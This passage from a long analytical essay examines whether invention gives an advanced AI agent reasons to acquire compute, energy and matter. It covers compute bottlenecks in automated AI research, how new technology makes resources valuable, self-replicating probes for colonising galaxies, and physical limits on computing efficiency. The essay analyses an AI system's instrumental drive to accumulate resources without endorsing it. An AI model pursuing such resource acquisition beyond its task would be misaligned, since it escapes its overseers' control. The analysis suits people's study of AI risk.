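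The 0.7 is a rough figure based on labour's share of spending on research and development, which is about 70% in data from the US National Science Foundation. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that human labour and cognitive labour differ. Some wages pay people to operate equipment, which would lower the exponent for thinking, but AI systems might take over some work that now counts as non-labour spending, which would raise it. The share also describes today's laboratories, and an agent whose thinking had increased a thousandfold would be working in very different conditions.

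The form of the function matters even more than the exponent. The Cobb–Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. In the general constant-σ formula, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and both inputs starting at 1, a thousandfold rise in thinking raises effort about 503-fold at σ = 2 but only 3.3-fold at σ = 0.5, where even infinite thinking would add little more. The 126-fold figure therefore depends on an assumption about how well thinking can replace equipment, and estimates of σ for AI research vary.

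MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think physical limits would prevent technological progress from accelerating rapidly. In their model, making technology advance ten times as fast requires an immediate increase of about 80-fold in thinking if equipment stays fixed, compared with about 21-fold if thinking were the only input. Even on conservative assumptions, they expect AI research effort to grow around ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, far more than the 80-fold increase needed.

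They also argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the best ones, and there would be strong incentives to invest in equipment and run more experiments. This is a good reply to the worry that a shortage of laboratories would hold AI research back. But it also supports the claim that invention gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, since the incentive to build laboratories comes from having so much thought to apply in them.

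### Ideas that cost almost nothing

The most serious objection to the premise is based on how ideas differ from physical resources. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) describes technology as instructions for combining raw materials. After someone has paid to create the instructions, anyone who has them can use them "over and over again at no additional cost". Economists call such a good nonrival, because one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. A tonne of copper and an hour of processor time are both rival.

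Some instructions also take almost no resources to create. A mathematician with pencil and paper might find a faster algorithm for computing pi, and the pi-computing agent could find it too, using very little electricity. If most valuable inventions were like this, an agent could become far more capable without acquiring more resources.

The answer depends on distinguishing the resources used to find an idea, to test it and to apply it at scale. Suppose the agent has 1,000 kilowatt-hours and uses 1 of them to find an algorithm that halves the energy needed per digit. It uses another 9 to check the algorithm against digits it already knows. The remaining 990 produce about 145 trillion digits, up from the 73 trillion it could have computed with the old method. Applying the algorithm takes 99% of the energy because the agent can reuse the idea for every digit but needs more electricity to compute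 each one.

Romer's own example has the same structure. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then makes 100,000 disks a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the disk again. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte disk, the second factory would add 3 million megabytes of storage a year rather than 2 million. The better design and the second factory therefore each make the other more valuable.

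Because an agent has to find an idea only once, it can justify using more resources in the search if it will apply the idea on a larger scale. With 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the pi-computing agent can compute more digits by switching to the new algorithm as long as finding and testing it takes less than 500. With 2,000 kilowatt-hours, the limit is 1,000. Romer draws a similar conclusion about economies, where larger markets lead to more research.

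Still, the resources used to apply an idea shouldn't count as resources used to invent it. The pi-computing agent would have used its electricity to compute digits with or without the new algorithm. If the algorithm gives it a reason to get more electricity, that is because electricity has become more valuable to it, which is the second step of the argument. Counting the same electricity under the first step too would overstate the case. The exception is a technology that improves through production, because making panels or aircraft both applies the current design and helps the search for a better one.

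The premise therefore covers many inventions but not all. It holds for most new drugs, materials and machines, which researchers can't develop without physical trials, and for manufactured goods to the extent that the maker learns from producing them. It also holds for algorithms that take a lot of compute to find or test. A proof or algorithm that the agent can work out and check on otherwise idle hardware uses compute too, but gives the agent no reason to acquire more. The hard cases are ideas that take few resources to think of but many to check, such as a new way of training AI systems that a researcher can write down in an afternoon but can't properly judge without a large training run.

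## How far thinking can replace compute in AI research

AI research has many of these hard cases. Economists and AI researchers have studied how far thinking can replace the compute needed for experiments, because the answer affects whether AI progress could keep speeding up through better software alone, a possibility they call a software intelligence explosion. The answer also affects how much a very capable agent would gain from more chips.

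### A ceiling when compute is fixed

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, uses the constant-σ formula to describe the pace of software progress. The formula gives thinking and compute equal weights of 0.5 and raises each to the power ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. With compute fixed, this limits the speed-up to a factor of 0.5^(1/ρ). Unlimited thinking would speed up research at most 32-fold at ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83) and about 5.7-fold at ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.71). Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2-fold and about 100-fold.

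Research gets close to a low ceiling quickly and to a high one slowly:

| Increase in thinking | Speed-up at ρ = −0.4 | Speed-up at ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

The value of ρ matters little for the first tenfold increase in thinking but a great deal later, so it is hard to estimate ρ from the early stages of automated research.

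The equal weights are an assumption, and the ceiling is very sensitive to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds in research on that basis would lower the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

Research at the ceiling would still be much faster than today, but it might slow down over time. If ideas keep getting harder to find, an agent at the ceiling can compensate by getting more compute but not by thinking harder. Doubling both inputs doubles output in this formula, so once thinking is effectively unlimited, doubling compute doubles the maximum speed.

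### Estimates from four laboratories

Economists often estimate σ from how firms respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, so if σ is high, compute per employee should have risen a lot.

How far thinking can replace compute depends on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu count raw processing, they get a σ of 2.58, which means that thinking and compute replace each other easily. When they instead count the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, they get −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments.

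The two results differ because processing got cheaper while frontier-scale experiments got more expensive. If the price of processing falls to a quarter while the largest training runs grow 16-fold, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much. The laboratories used far more processing per employee as its price fell, which suggests that processing and people can easily replace each other. But they also kept paying for larger experiments as the price of each one rose, rather than hiring more people, which suggests that people can't replace experiments at that scale.

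The data are weak, especially for frontier-scale experiments. Laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. As a result, the number of frontier-scale experiments per firm is constant in their data, and the estimate near zero comes from changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio is about nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

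An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, which depends only on changes. The estimate would be wrong if the ratio drifted as the laboratories grew, which is quite possible. Much of the wage data is also guesswork, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. Using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, gives a σ of 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49 and −0.77. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ for raw compute to 0.89. Because that is slightly below 1, there would be a ceiling, at about 325-fold with equal weights. The estimates near zero are more stable, but their stability is less reassuring because they all share the one-third assumption.

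There is one statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute result. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change σ, but it moves σ from 2.58 to about zero. However, the raw-compute estimate relies less on the weakest data. Both estimates cover only the effect of more thinking, not better thinking, because the model treats all labour as equally skilled.

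Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, propose a direct test in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Laboratories could make this cheaper by using AI agents instead of people. A laboratory could also ask its managers, at even lower cost, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

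### Would the bottleneck come early or late?

Epoch AI has argued that a software-only acceleration would end early. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but that inputs often substitute poorly for each other elsewhere in the economy, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If σ is that low in AI research, it argues, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Forethought isn't sure how Epoch reached the tenfold figure, but reconstructs the argument from the ceiling of about 5.7.

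Forethought expects the bottleneck to come late, if at all. It points out that studies of σ often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software intelligence explosion would increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to rely on any constant σ over that range, including both the manufacturing figure and the values Forethought prefers.

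Its other main argument infers ρ from the maximum speed-up that unlimited thinking could produce. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Forethought therefore finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is less than tenfold, which rules out any ρ below about −0.3. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and someone who thinks most progress depends on large experiments could accept a low maximum.

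Forethought also argues that σ may rise over time. A firm that suddenly gains workers has too few machines for them at first, but it eventually finds ways of working that suit its new mix of workers and machines. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise their research in days or weeks. In the extreme case, enough of them could work through a neural network's calculations by thought alone and so replace the experiment completely. That example shows little about an agent whose own thinking runs on chips, because simulating a network this way would almost certainly take more compute than running it.

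The two sides disagree most about how large the experiments need to be. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so an agent with fixed compute can run more experiments. This doesn't help if the experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs and those runs use the same algorithms, because both then benefit equally. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen a lot over ten years, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

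Forethought, which makes a leading case against the compute bottleneck, estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would become a serious constraint only after several orders of magnitude of progress. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

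Forethought's argument from history assumes that algorithmic progress happened separately from the growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that much of it was tied to that growth. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

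Researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Including other inventions from the literature, they estimate that the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

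Most of the remaining gain seems to come from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with Transformers, the design behind modern language models. The advantage of Transformers grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a 77-fold difference.

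Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation.

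If the extrapolation is roughly right, a developer still using 2012 levels of compute would have gained little from most of this progress. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may have come from using an idea from 2017 in larger training runs. That would explain why measured progress didn't slow as frontier experiments became scarcer.

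Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which algorithms of quality A and training compute T produce a capability level of

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 10, C is 100, and better algorithms alone add nothing. Doubling compute alone raises C to 200. If the agent has already found algorithms of quality 20, doubling its compute raises C to 400. The better algorithms therefore triple the gain from doubling compute, from 100 to 300.

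Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, less pessimistically, that scale-dependence may partly reflect which algorithms researchers looked for. Laboratories that expected to have more compute every year had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. Some university groups already look for them, and an agent that expected its compute to stay fixed would have good reason to do the same. This explanation is in line with Acemoglu's account of directed technical change.

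It is also unclear whether an agent needs large experiments to discover large-scale algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues saw the advantage of Transformers widen even in models that are tiny by current standards, which suggests that small experiments can reveal a lot. But in their other example, small experiments were not enough. In 2020, researchers published a rule for balancing model size and data that turned out to be wrong, partly because they had fitted it to models that were too small. That rule and the correct one perform about equally well within the range they tested, and the difference appears only at larger scales.

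In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether the compute needed for AI experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs. The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They conclude from the limited data available that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments do need this extra compute, and they call the overall evidence on compute mixed.

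### Can progress accelerate on fixed compute?

Even without a shortage of experiments, better AI systems would have to speed up research by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration when AI progress keeps getting faster although human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition for it is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

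(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by about 6.5%, when capabilities are measured as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for AI models. The middle number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

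Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true number would be even lower. But 9% is an average over the period, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. A shortage of experimental compute would have the opposite effect, because it would weaken the effect of better AI systems on research.

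In an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' budget covered processors for experiments as well as for thinking, so a lack of compute doesn't seem to have stopped them, and they may have run out of ideas. The result comes from a single run on one task, but it suggests that an agent can have little use for more compute if its thinking isn't good enough.

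*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two ways AI systems' thinking can improve. The systems can become capable of more research tasks, or do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already perform. In the model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so each gets less.

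Tadepalli estimates the return to research effort for improvements in capability and in efficiency, where a return above 1 is enough to sustain acceleration. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values below 1. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, acceleration sustains itself 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to span that evidence.

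The 49% figure also doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments or training. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli states that it can't show when such a shortage would prevent an explosion. If compute for experiments or training is essential, acceleration is less likely than in the simulations.

In another 37% of the simulations, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not. More chips could make up the difference, because in Tadepalli's model the supply of automated research labour is efficiency multiplied by compute. An agent in this position could keep its research accelerating by acquiring compute fast enough, but not through better software alone.

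More compute may also be useful when it doesn't affect whether progress feeds on itself. In the basic model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), that depends on how strongly each improvement helps produce the next, compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. Extra compute can speed up progress without changing either, so an agent that wants results sooner would still have reason to acquire it.

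### What one more chip is worth

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands. So it is reasonable to ask what happens to the value of compute when thinking increases a thousandfold. In the equal-weights formula, with compute held fixed at first, the results are:

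| σ | Speed-up in research | Increase in the marginal product of compute | Further gain from then doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4.9-fold | 9.1-fold | 91% |
| 0.83 | 10.4-fold | 16.7-fold | 73% |
| 1 | 31.6-fold | 31.6-fold | 41% |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | 9.5-fold | 1% |

If compute is the bottleneck, software progress is much slower, but the agent can nearly double the rate of progress by doubling its compute. If thinking replaces compute as easily as Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate implies, research is already 330 times as fast, and doubling compute speeds it up by about 1%. The agent then has less reason to acquire more chips, though it still has some.

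How much the value of extra compute changes depends on the agent's goal. One more unit of compute adds about nine times as much research as before at both ends of the table, so an agent that values every unit of research equally gains about the same from it at either end. An agent with a logarithmic goal values percentage gains, so another unit of compute becomes 1.9 times as valuable to it as before at σ = 0.71, is equally valuable at σ = 1, and falls to about 3% of its former value at σ = 2.58.

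After the thousandfold increase in thinking, another unit of compute adds about 16,000 times as much research as another unit of thinking at σ = 0.71, but only about 15 times as much at σ = 2.58. A severe bottleneck therefore gives the agent a very strong reason to put its next effort into chips rather than more thinking.

All of this counts only the compute an agent uses for experiments. Thinking also takes compute, so an agent that replaces experiments with thought may just move its chips from one use to the other. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Better thinking reduces an agent's need for chips only if it uses less compute than the experiments it replaces.

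## How new technology makes resources more valuable

More compute is worth having only if an agent has something useful to run on it. Bostrom argues more generally that the value of resources depends on their uses, which depend on the available technology. He adds that with mature technology, an agent could turn space, time, matter and energy into something that serves almost any goal.

For example, a tonne of rock is useless to the pi-computing agent if the agent can't turn it into processors or disks. An invention that lets the agent do so makes the rock valuable.

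### New uses

The economist Erich Zimmermann developed this idea in the 1930s. *Resourceship* (Bradley, 2007) quotes his slogan that "Resources are not, they become". Zimmermann wrote that before there were people, the Earth had coal beds, oil pools and waterfalls but no resources, because a resource is a function that a substance can perform for someone, not the substance itself. Until people know how to use a substance, it is only "neutral stuff". *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth* (Hill, 1990) adds that new technology can turn even obstacles into resources.

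Uranium, for example, had no known use when it was discovered in 1789, and its later uses were mostly decorative. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Leads to Idaho*, potters used it in orange and yellow glazes and photographers used it to tint pictures, which took only a few hundred tons of ore a year worldwide. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO* reports that vanadium miners on the Colorado Plateau in the 1930s regarded uranium as waste and left most of it in their tailings piles.

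One of the purest deposits was at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. The National Park Service's *Staten Island, New York* explains that the mine made its money from radium, which people used to treat cancer and make luminous paint. Demand for radium fell in the 1930s. When the mine flooded, Edgar Sengier, director of the mining company Union Minière, decided it wasn't worth restoring.

Then, in December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission. British scientists warned Sengier about what might happen if Germany got the ore, and in 1940 he shipped about 1,200 tons of it to a warehouse on Staten Island, where it sat for more than two years. The US State Department asked him for cobalt and ignored his suggestion that it should want uranium instead. But when the second in command of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, heard about the ore in 1942, he quickly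 arranged to buy it, along with the stockpiles still in Africa. The ore was essential to the project, which knew how to use it. In 2022, mines produced almost 50,000 tonnes of uranium, nearly all of it for nuclear power.

Uranium and knowledge of fission are clearly complements, because a country needs both to build a uranium bomb. Without the knowledge, it can still use uranium to make orange glazes. Union Minière supplied about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's uranium, and the National Park Service says that without the company's Congo ore, the project would arguably have been unable to produce the bombs dropped on Japan.

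### When invention removes a use

Resources can also lose value, as radium did when demand for it declined. A new technology directly caused a more dramatic decline in Chile's nitrate trade. In the early twentieth century, farmers and explosives makers got much of their nitrogen from sodium nitrate mined in the Atacama Desert. In 1913, the German company BASF began making ammonia on an industrial scale from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. This gave the world another source of nitrogen, and by the 1930s the Chilean trade had collapsed.

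Zimmermann's theory allows for such losses. He wrote that progress always brings a net gain, but that in "creating the better, we must often destroy the good."

Synthetic ammonia ruined the nitrate trade, but making it created a large new demand for hydrogen and energy. Each tonne of ammonia contains about 178 kilograms of hydrogen, which manufacturers get mostly from natural gas and coal. Ammonia plants also need energy to run the process at high temperature and pressure. They now make more than 150 million tonnes of ammonia a year and use roughly 1–2% of the world's energy.

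When an invention eliminates one use of a resource, the resource loses much more value if it had only a few uses than if it had many. Suppose an agent has n uses for a resource, and using r units for any one of them produces a value of √r. Splitting R units evenly among the uses gives a total value of √(nR), so the resource's marginal value is proportional to √n. If an invention then eliminates one use, the resource loses all its marginal value if that was its only use, 29% if it had two, and 0.5% if it had a hundred.

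Invention is much more likely to raise the value of generic resources, such as energy and matter, than of particular ones, such as nitrate. Energy and matter have a vast number of uses, and when one use disappears, whatever replaces it will probably need some of both. The increase in value isn't guaranteed, because some inventions do an old job with less energy. Whether such savings reduce an economy's total energy use is a separate question.

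Price history seems to count against the claim. Bradley credits the economist Julian Simon with showing that the prices of minerals and other natural resources have behaved much like those of goods people can reproduce, whereas one might expect them to rise if inventions keep adding uses for resources. Coal is an early example. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted a threatening rise in England's coal costs within a century. Demand grew by about 3% a year until 1880 and 2% a year for the rest of the century, more than doubling, yet the price barely changed after inflation.

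This is weak evidence because a market price reflects the value of the last tonne people buy. If new uses raise demand while better mining keeps costs down, people buy more until another tonne is worth no more than its price. Coal could therefore have become more valuable at any given quantity without its price rising. But demand could also have grown because there were more people, so the coal figures don't show whether new technology made coal more valuable.

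Bradley is more optimistic, holding that human knowledge is the ultimate resource and that people can keep creating new supplies of minerals. If so, a very inventive agent might never run short of anything, but it would still have to take control of the "neutral stuff" before using it. If knowledge turns more kinds of matter into resources, a more knowledgeable agent will find more things worth acquiring, including things nobody wanted before.

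### Cheaper acquisition

New technology can also make resources easier to acquire, which raises the net benefit of acquiring them without raising their marginal value.

In the one-input model, an agent with a curved goal keeps acquiring a resource until its marginal value, A^(1−γ) × R^(−γ), falls to the cost q of one more unit, measured by how much paying it sets back the goal. Solving for R gives

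R = (A^(1−γ)/q)^(1/γ).

If A doubles and the cost q stays the same, the agent acquires more of the resource when γ is below 1 and less when γ is above 1. If q also halves, R changes by a factor of 2^((2−γ)/γ). The agent then acquires 26% more at γ = 1.5, the same amount as before at γ = 2, and 21% less at γ = 3. Technology that improves both the use and the acquisition of a resource can therefore lead some agents with γ above 1 to acquire more, even though better use alone would lead them to acquire less.

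Bostrom's extreme example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. He argues that an agent with this technology could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching a single successful probe, assuming nobody else is there. This would be worthwhile if the additional resources had even a little value to the agent. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use them to build better defences for the planet or to run computers that work out how best to manage it.

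*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) traces the idea of exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes back to at least 1980, when Robert Freitas and Frank Tipler each published on it. Carl Sagan and William Newman criticised the idea in 1983. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) cites one of their objections, that Tipler's estimate of about 300 million years to explore the galaxy was too optimistic because the probes would consume so much mass.

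In Freitas's design, the part that copies itself weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to make a copy. If every copy kept making more copies, together they would outweigh Mercury after 60 doublings, or 30,000 years. An agent would have good reason to prevent this, since probes that turn everything into more probes leave no resources for its goal.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose sending probes directly to every galaxy within reach, rather than from star to star. The plan needs only two or three generations of probes.

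The plan starts with a Dyson swarm, a large collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines on Mercury would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels, which would power them to mine the planet and launch the material into space. There it would be made into more collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of Mercury's material is suitable, that a tenth of the available energy goes into launching it, and that each batch takes five years to process. Because the power supply would keep growing, the machines would use up the whole planet in about 31 years.

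The swarm would then power a launcher for the probes. In the fusion version, each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which makes the copies, and the rocket and fuel needed to slow down at its destination, for a total of 15 tonnes. At 80% of the speed of light, such probes could reach 762 million galaxies. Sending two to each galaxy, in case one hits dust on the way, takes about 1.52 billion probes. At 8.99×10²⁰ joules each, their total kinetic energy is 1.37×10³⁰ joules.

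The Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of this into usable power and that the launcher passes half of that on to the probes. The launches therefore take

1.37×10³⁰ / (3.8×10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

which is six hours of the swarm's output, or about 28 microseconds per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate the time for other rockets, and for a replicator as heavy as Freitas's:

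| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies | Launch time with 30 g replicator | Launch time with 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The agent spends energy to gain access to vastly more energy, so the curvature of its goal matters much less than it would if the agent had to give up something else. The exchange looks very good as long as the agent has some use for more energy than one star provides, it can wait millions or billions of years for the return, and nobody else takes the energy first.

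The figures leave out the resources needed to invent the technology. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce under their own control anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task that can be performed. They chose 30 grams partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that produces more acorns. Their budget therefore estimates how little acquisition could require of an agent that already has very advanced technology.

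Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. By their rocket equation, halving the fusion rocket's efficiency would make each probe about 220 times as heavy, because it would need more fuel to slow down, including fuel to slow the extra fuel. The launches would then take nearly two months of the swarm's output instead of six hours. They say that ten times as much large-particle dust would make it problematic to reach galaxies beyond our immediate neighbours. At 99% of the speed of light, their formula gives about 31 launches for each probe expected to reach the farthest galaxies, and more than 700 trillion with the extra dust. The slower fusion probes would then need at most about 1,000 launches per galaxy.

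Acquiring resources could therefore still take relatively little energy even if the energy budget is far off, but it could be impossible if a more basic assumption is false, such as that replicators can survive the journey and work when they arrive. The lack of any sign of aliens gives some reason for doubt. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in up to 388 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out five billion years ago. They consider the possibility that the limits of technology are much lower than they assumed, but the lack of aliens could also mean that intelligent life is extremely rare.

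### Limits on efficiency

An agent can respond to a shortage of resources by using them more efficiently, but only up to a point. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, perfect solar collectors and a perfect launcher would reduce the launch time from six hours to one. After that, the agent could launch more probes of the same mass at the same speed only by using more energy.

For computing, the best-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

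E = k × T × ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Chips are still far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or roughly 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit. But an ordinary circuit erases many bits during each operation. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, but the improvement is small compared with this gap.

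For now, the limit on efficiency gives an agent little reason to acquire energy instead of improving its chips, because efficiency can still grow by a factor of 250,000, or about 18 doublings. But an agent's energy supply can grow much more. Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts, and the Sun's output is about 19 trillion times as large, which is 44 doublings. An agent that started with humanity's energy supply and wanted to keep doubling its computing could get only about 18 of those doublings from efficiency.

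As an agent approaches maximum efficiency, better technology can increase its output less. An agent at 1% of maximum efficiency could increase its output 100-fold with the same energy. At 90%, perfect technology would add only 11%, so doubling output would require at least 80% more energy.

The limit also leads the agent to acquire more of the resource. In the earlier example, where output is A×R, the agent split 10 units of effort evenly, for 5 units of technology and 5 of the resource. Now suppose the agent gets another 10 units of effort, but A can't go above 5. It should spend all the new effort on the resource, which gives R = 15 and an output of 75. Without the limit, it would have split the new effort evenly too, ending up with 10 units of each and an output of 100.

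But A stops growing at technological maturity, so the marginal value of the resource stops rising too. Each additional unit then keeps the same value for an agent with a linear goal, but becomes less valuable to an agent with a curved goal as it acquires more. Acquiring resources becomes more worthwhile relative to research, because further research can improve technology only a little. The limit doesn't matter to an agent whose goal doesn't benefit from more output.

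### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer might avoid it by not erasing any. An ordinary AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, which usually isn't enough to recover the inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the operation backwards. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed how a computer could do any computation reversibly. The computer keeps a record of its intermediate steps, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards to clear the record. Omohundro lists reversible computation among the results he expects from an agent's drive for efficiency.

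If reversible computing worked well, it could let the agent do far more computing with the same energy. However, Bennett's method takes extra memory and about twice as many steps. Reversible hardware would also have to run slowly to save energy, because in many designs the energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes.

We can see what this means for resources with a simple model. Suppose an operation that takes τ seconds loses d/τ joules, where d is a constant. An agent with N devices then performs N/τ operations a second and uses Nd/τ² watts. If it has P watts available, the most operations it can perform per second is

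√(P × N / d).

To double its computing without using more power, the agent needs four times as much hardware, with each device running at half the speed. The extra hardware also doubles the computing that an additional watt makes possible. Energy and hardware are therefore complements in this model, at least for an agent with a linear goal. Reversible computing would reduce the agent's need for energy by increasing its need for matter, and more of both would still let it compute more.

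The model leaves out some losses that would limit the savings. Real devices leak energy even when they run slowly, so at some point slowing them down further saves no more energy. Correcting errors also erases information, so Landauer's limit applies to that part of the computation.

Computing at a lower temperature involves a similar trade-off. At 30 kelvin, Landauer's limit is a tenth of what it is at 300 kelvin. A computer in deep space could stay that cold by radiating its heat away, whereas a refrigerator on Earth would use at least as much energy as the lower temperature saved. But a surface at 30 kelvin radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 kelvin. To erase bits at the same rate, the colder computer would use a tenth of the energy but need 1,000 times the radiator area.

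## When technology lets an agent manage with less

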